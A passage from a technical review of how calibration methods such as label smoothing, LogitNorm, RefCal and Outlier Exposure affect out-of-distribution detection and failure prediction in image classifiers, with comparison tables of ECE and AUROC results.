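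ELogitNorm detects about as well as LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 96.7% on the far sets and 92.9% on the near ones. Maximum softmax probability normally uses raw logits. If Ding and colleagues used them too, the probabilities that produced their SVHN score of 98.3% have an ECE of 26.7%, and the ECE of 1.8% comes from a different set of probabilities from the same network.

Using a separate scale for each image can change how the images rank by confidence. With only two classes, ELogitNorm's scaling would make the gap between the logits equal to ‖*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>‖ for every image, so every prediction would have the same confidence. The predictions could be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence would be useless for detection. With ten classes, some variation in confidence remains, but not necessarily the variation that helps detection.

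The gains also depend on how unfamiliar the new images are, so testing only on SVHN can miss a loss. When Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm raised the AUROC on SVHN from 78.4% to 88.6% but lowered it on CIFAR-10, which is more similar to the training data, from 78.5% to 76.0%.

### How a calibration method can hurt detection

Lowering confidence by a similar amount on all images, as temperature scaling does, doesn't harm detection. Detection gets worse when a method lowers confidence most on easy, familiar images, because this shrinks the confidence gap between them and unfamiliar images.

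Label smoothing does this. Suppose the correct class's logit is ahead of each of the other nine by the same amount, *d*. With 5% smoothing, the loss is:

$$L(d) = \ln\bigl(1 + 9e^{-d}\bigr) + 0.05\,d$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as *d* grows. The second is a charge for every further unit of lead.

| Lead, *d* | Confidence | Cross-entropy | With label smoothing |
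|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.370 | 0.520 |
| 5.1 | 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.308 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.403 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.600 |

Under cross-entropy, an easy photograph of a horse might have a lead of 12 and a harder one a lead of 8. A house number with a lead of 6 would have a confidence of 0.98, which is much too high, but it would still rank below both horses. Under label smoothing, the best lead is 5.1 for every training image, however easy, so both horses have a confidence of around 0.95. A house number with a lead of 5.2 can then rank above them. Calibration may well have improved, since 0.95 is close to the accuracy of a good CIFAR-10 network.

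Label smoothing had the lowest or second-lowest SVHN score on every network in the focal loss tables. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found the same on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where label smoothing scored 92.6% on SVHN and cross-entropy scored 95.9%. They also went down the ranking from the most confident image, tracking what share of the images so far were real CIFAR-10 photographs. Label smoothing lowered this score from 96.9% to 86.8%, but FPR95, which depends on the least confident photographs, improved slightly, from 30.5% to 29.3%. House numbers evidently now ranked among the most confident photographs, as the bunching argument predicts. Adding RefCal to MMCE produced a similar drop, from 98.4% to 85.8%, so label smoothing isn't the only possible cause of such a drop.

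MbLS offers a further check because it limits a logit gap only beyond a margin, which Xie and colleagues set at 10. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed ECE, so the limit probably had little effect, and AUROC barely changed either. On Tiny ImageNet, where the limit did have an effect, ECE fell from 5.54% to 1.42% and AUROC fell by 3.4 points.

EUA-Cal lowers confidence selectively. Its penalty for each image depends on the network's prediction early in training, so confidence can stay near full for an image that was easy at epoch 60. This would explain why EUA-Cal was the only method in the Tiny ImageNet comparison to beat cross-entropy at detection, although Xie and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

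Mixup carries a similar risk. Its blended labels mean that a network is seldom trained toward a target of 1, and Ni and colleagues note that strong blending makes it underconfident on ordinary images. If that underconfidence mainly affects easy photographs, detection should get worse. However, none of these five papers tests mixup against OOD images, and Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it raised AUROC on both unseen classes and noise. The difference from label smoothing is probably that mixup also trains the network to be unsure about strange-looking images.

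### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

The same bunching can affect failure prediction, the task of separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Refinement measures this separation. If label smoothing lowers the confidence of easy, correct predictions towards that of doubtful ones, a user who discards the least confident predictions will discard more correct ones.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an AUROC for this purpose on eight combinations of dataset and network. Label smoothing scored below cross-entropy on all eight, by 0.04 to 2.3 points, even though it improved ECE on four of them. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, for instance, ECE dropped from 29.5% to 4.1% while the AUROC fell from 95.1% to 92.8%.

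It is unclear whether these figures measure failure prediction. The network trained with cross-entropy scored 98.3% on a version of ImageNet where it misclassified more than half the images, which is remarkably high for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The paper's appendix describes the score as a measure of class separation. If that is what the code computes, the results show that label smoothing weakens class separation, a related quality, but they aren't direct evidence about failure prediction.

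Good failure prediction doesn't ensure good OOD detection either. Ray and Srivastava ranked each method's CIFAR-100 predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate as they accepted more of them. The average was 12.9% for VOLTA and 15.7% for Taylor-Sensus, a method that penalises widely spread logits. VOLTA was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 1.7% compared with 3.1%. But Taylor-Sensus was better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as OOD, with an AUROC of 72.4% compared with 68.7%. VOLTA's four-point lead in accuracy accounts for some of its lower error rate, so the averages overstate its advantage in failure prediction.

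### Training for low confidence on outliers

A more direct approach is to train the network on unfamiliar inputs and reward it for low-confidence predictions on them, as Kong and colleagues did with heavily perturbed texts.

The best-known version for images is Outlier Exposure, which uses a separate collection of outlier images. Ding and colleagues compared it with their own method in a response to reviewers. They trained on 200 ImageNet classes and used full-spectrum rules, so corrupted or unusually styled pictures of those classes counted as in-distribution.

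| Training | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.4 | 66.1 |
| LogitNorm | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| ELogitNorm | 52.3 | 73.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 56.6 | 60.8 |

Outlier Exposure was the best of the four methods on new classes that resemble the familiar ones and the worst on those that don't. Its results presumably depend largely on which outliers the network is trained on. Ding and colleagues don't report ECE for this comparison, so we can't tell whether calibration changed too. All the near-OOD scores are close to chance, which suggests that none of these methods separates a new class from a familiar class in an unusual style.

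### Restrained logits or better features

Calibration and detection may improve together partly because some methods stop logits from growing too large, but this can't be the whole explanation. Focal loss and logit normalisation restrain logits and often improve detection, whereas label smoothing also restrains them but usually makes detection worse.

Detection may depend on whether training preserves differences between images. Label smoothing gives every image the same target for the correct class's logit lead over the others. LogitNorm removes the reward for long logit vectors without setting a target for their length, so the length can still vary from image to image. When Ding and colleagues trained a network with only two features so that they could plot them, SVHN images lay closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 images. Shorter feature vectors give smaller logits and lower confidence.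 Tian and colleagues' length score relied on the same pattern.

Better features are the other candidate, and RefCal comes closest to testing it. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained networks with eight calibration methods, then used each method again to train a linear classifier on contrastive features. They report no ECE for the CIFAR-10 networks they tested on SVHN, but they do report it for a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer training images. CRL trains a network to rank right predictions above wrong ones, AUCM optimises an AUROC directly, and MDCA is a calibration penalty. The arrows show the change when RefCal is added.

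| Calibration method | ECE, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 9.35 → 8.60 | 95.9 → 97.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.42 → 3.09 | 97.0 → 97.9 |
| Label smoothing | 5.00 → 4.84 | 92.6 → 97.1 |
| MMCE | 9.30 → 9.71 | 98.3 → 97.3 |
| CRL | 10.90 → 8.59 | 96.3 → 97.5 |
| AUCM | 5.75 → 5.41 | 93.4 → 98.2 |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 5.45 → 3.16 | 97.1 → 97.3 |
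| MbLS | 7.05 → 5.52 | 96.4 → 97.2 |

RefCal improved both ECE and AUROC for seven methods and worsened both for the remaining method, MMCE. But the sizes of the two changes did not correspond. AUCM and label smoothing gained 4.8 and 4.5 points of AUROC, while their ECE fell by less than 0.4 points. For focal loss with MDCA, ECE fell by 2.3 points but AUROC rose by only 0.2 points.

The AUROCs also vary less on contrastive features, where they run from 97.1% to 98.2%, than when each method trains the whole network, where they run from 92.6% to 98.3%. Once the features are good, the choice of calibration loss makes little difference to detection, even if that choice is label smoothing. These results are probably from single runs. The contrastive training is also unusually long, so part of the benefit could come from the extra training rather than the contrastive loss.

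One row supports a direct effect of calibration on detection. Temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC of the cross-entropy network from 95.9% to 97.0%, a larger rise than any in the rescaling experiments of the focal loss papers. But the temperatures in this study did not reliably calibrate the networks. On Tiny ImageNet, scaling raised ECE from 7.3% to 27.0%.

Ni and colleagues' results also suggest that the features matter for detection. MaC-Cal, which does not change the features, lowered a ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points and raised AUROC by 0.8. PLP, which alters how the features develop during training, lowered ECE by only 1.1 points, to 2.97%, but raised AUROC by 3.5 points, to 91.5%, the highest in their comparison. The classifier still has some effect on detection, since VTST, another method that retrains the classifier on frozen features, had an AUROC of 83.5%, well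 below the ordinary network's 88.1%.

Changing the features does not guarantee better detection. PLP lowered ECE in two studies, but it was the best detector in Ni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test and the worst of six on Tiny ImageNet in Xie and colleagues' comparison.
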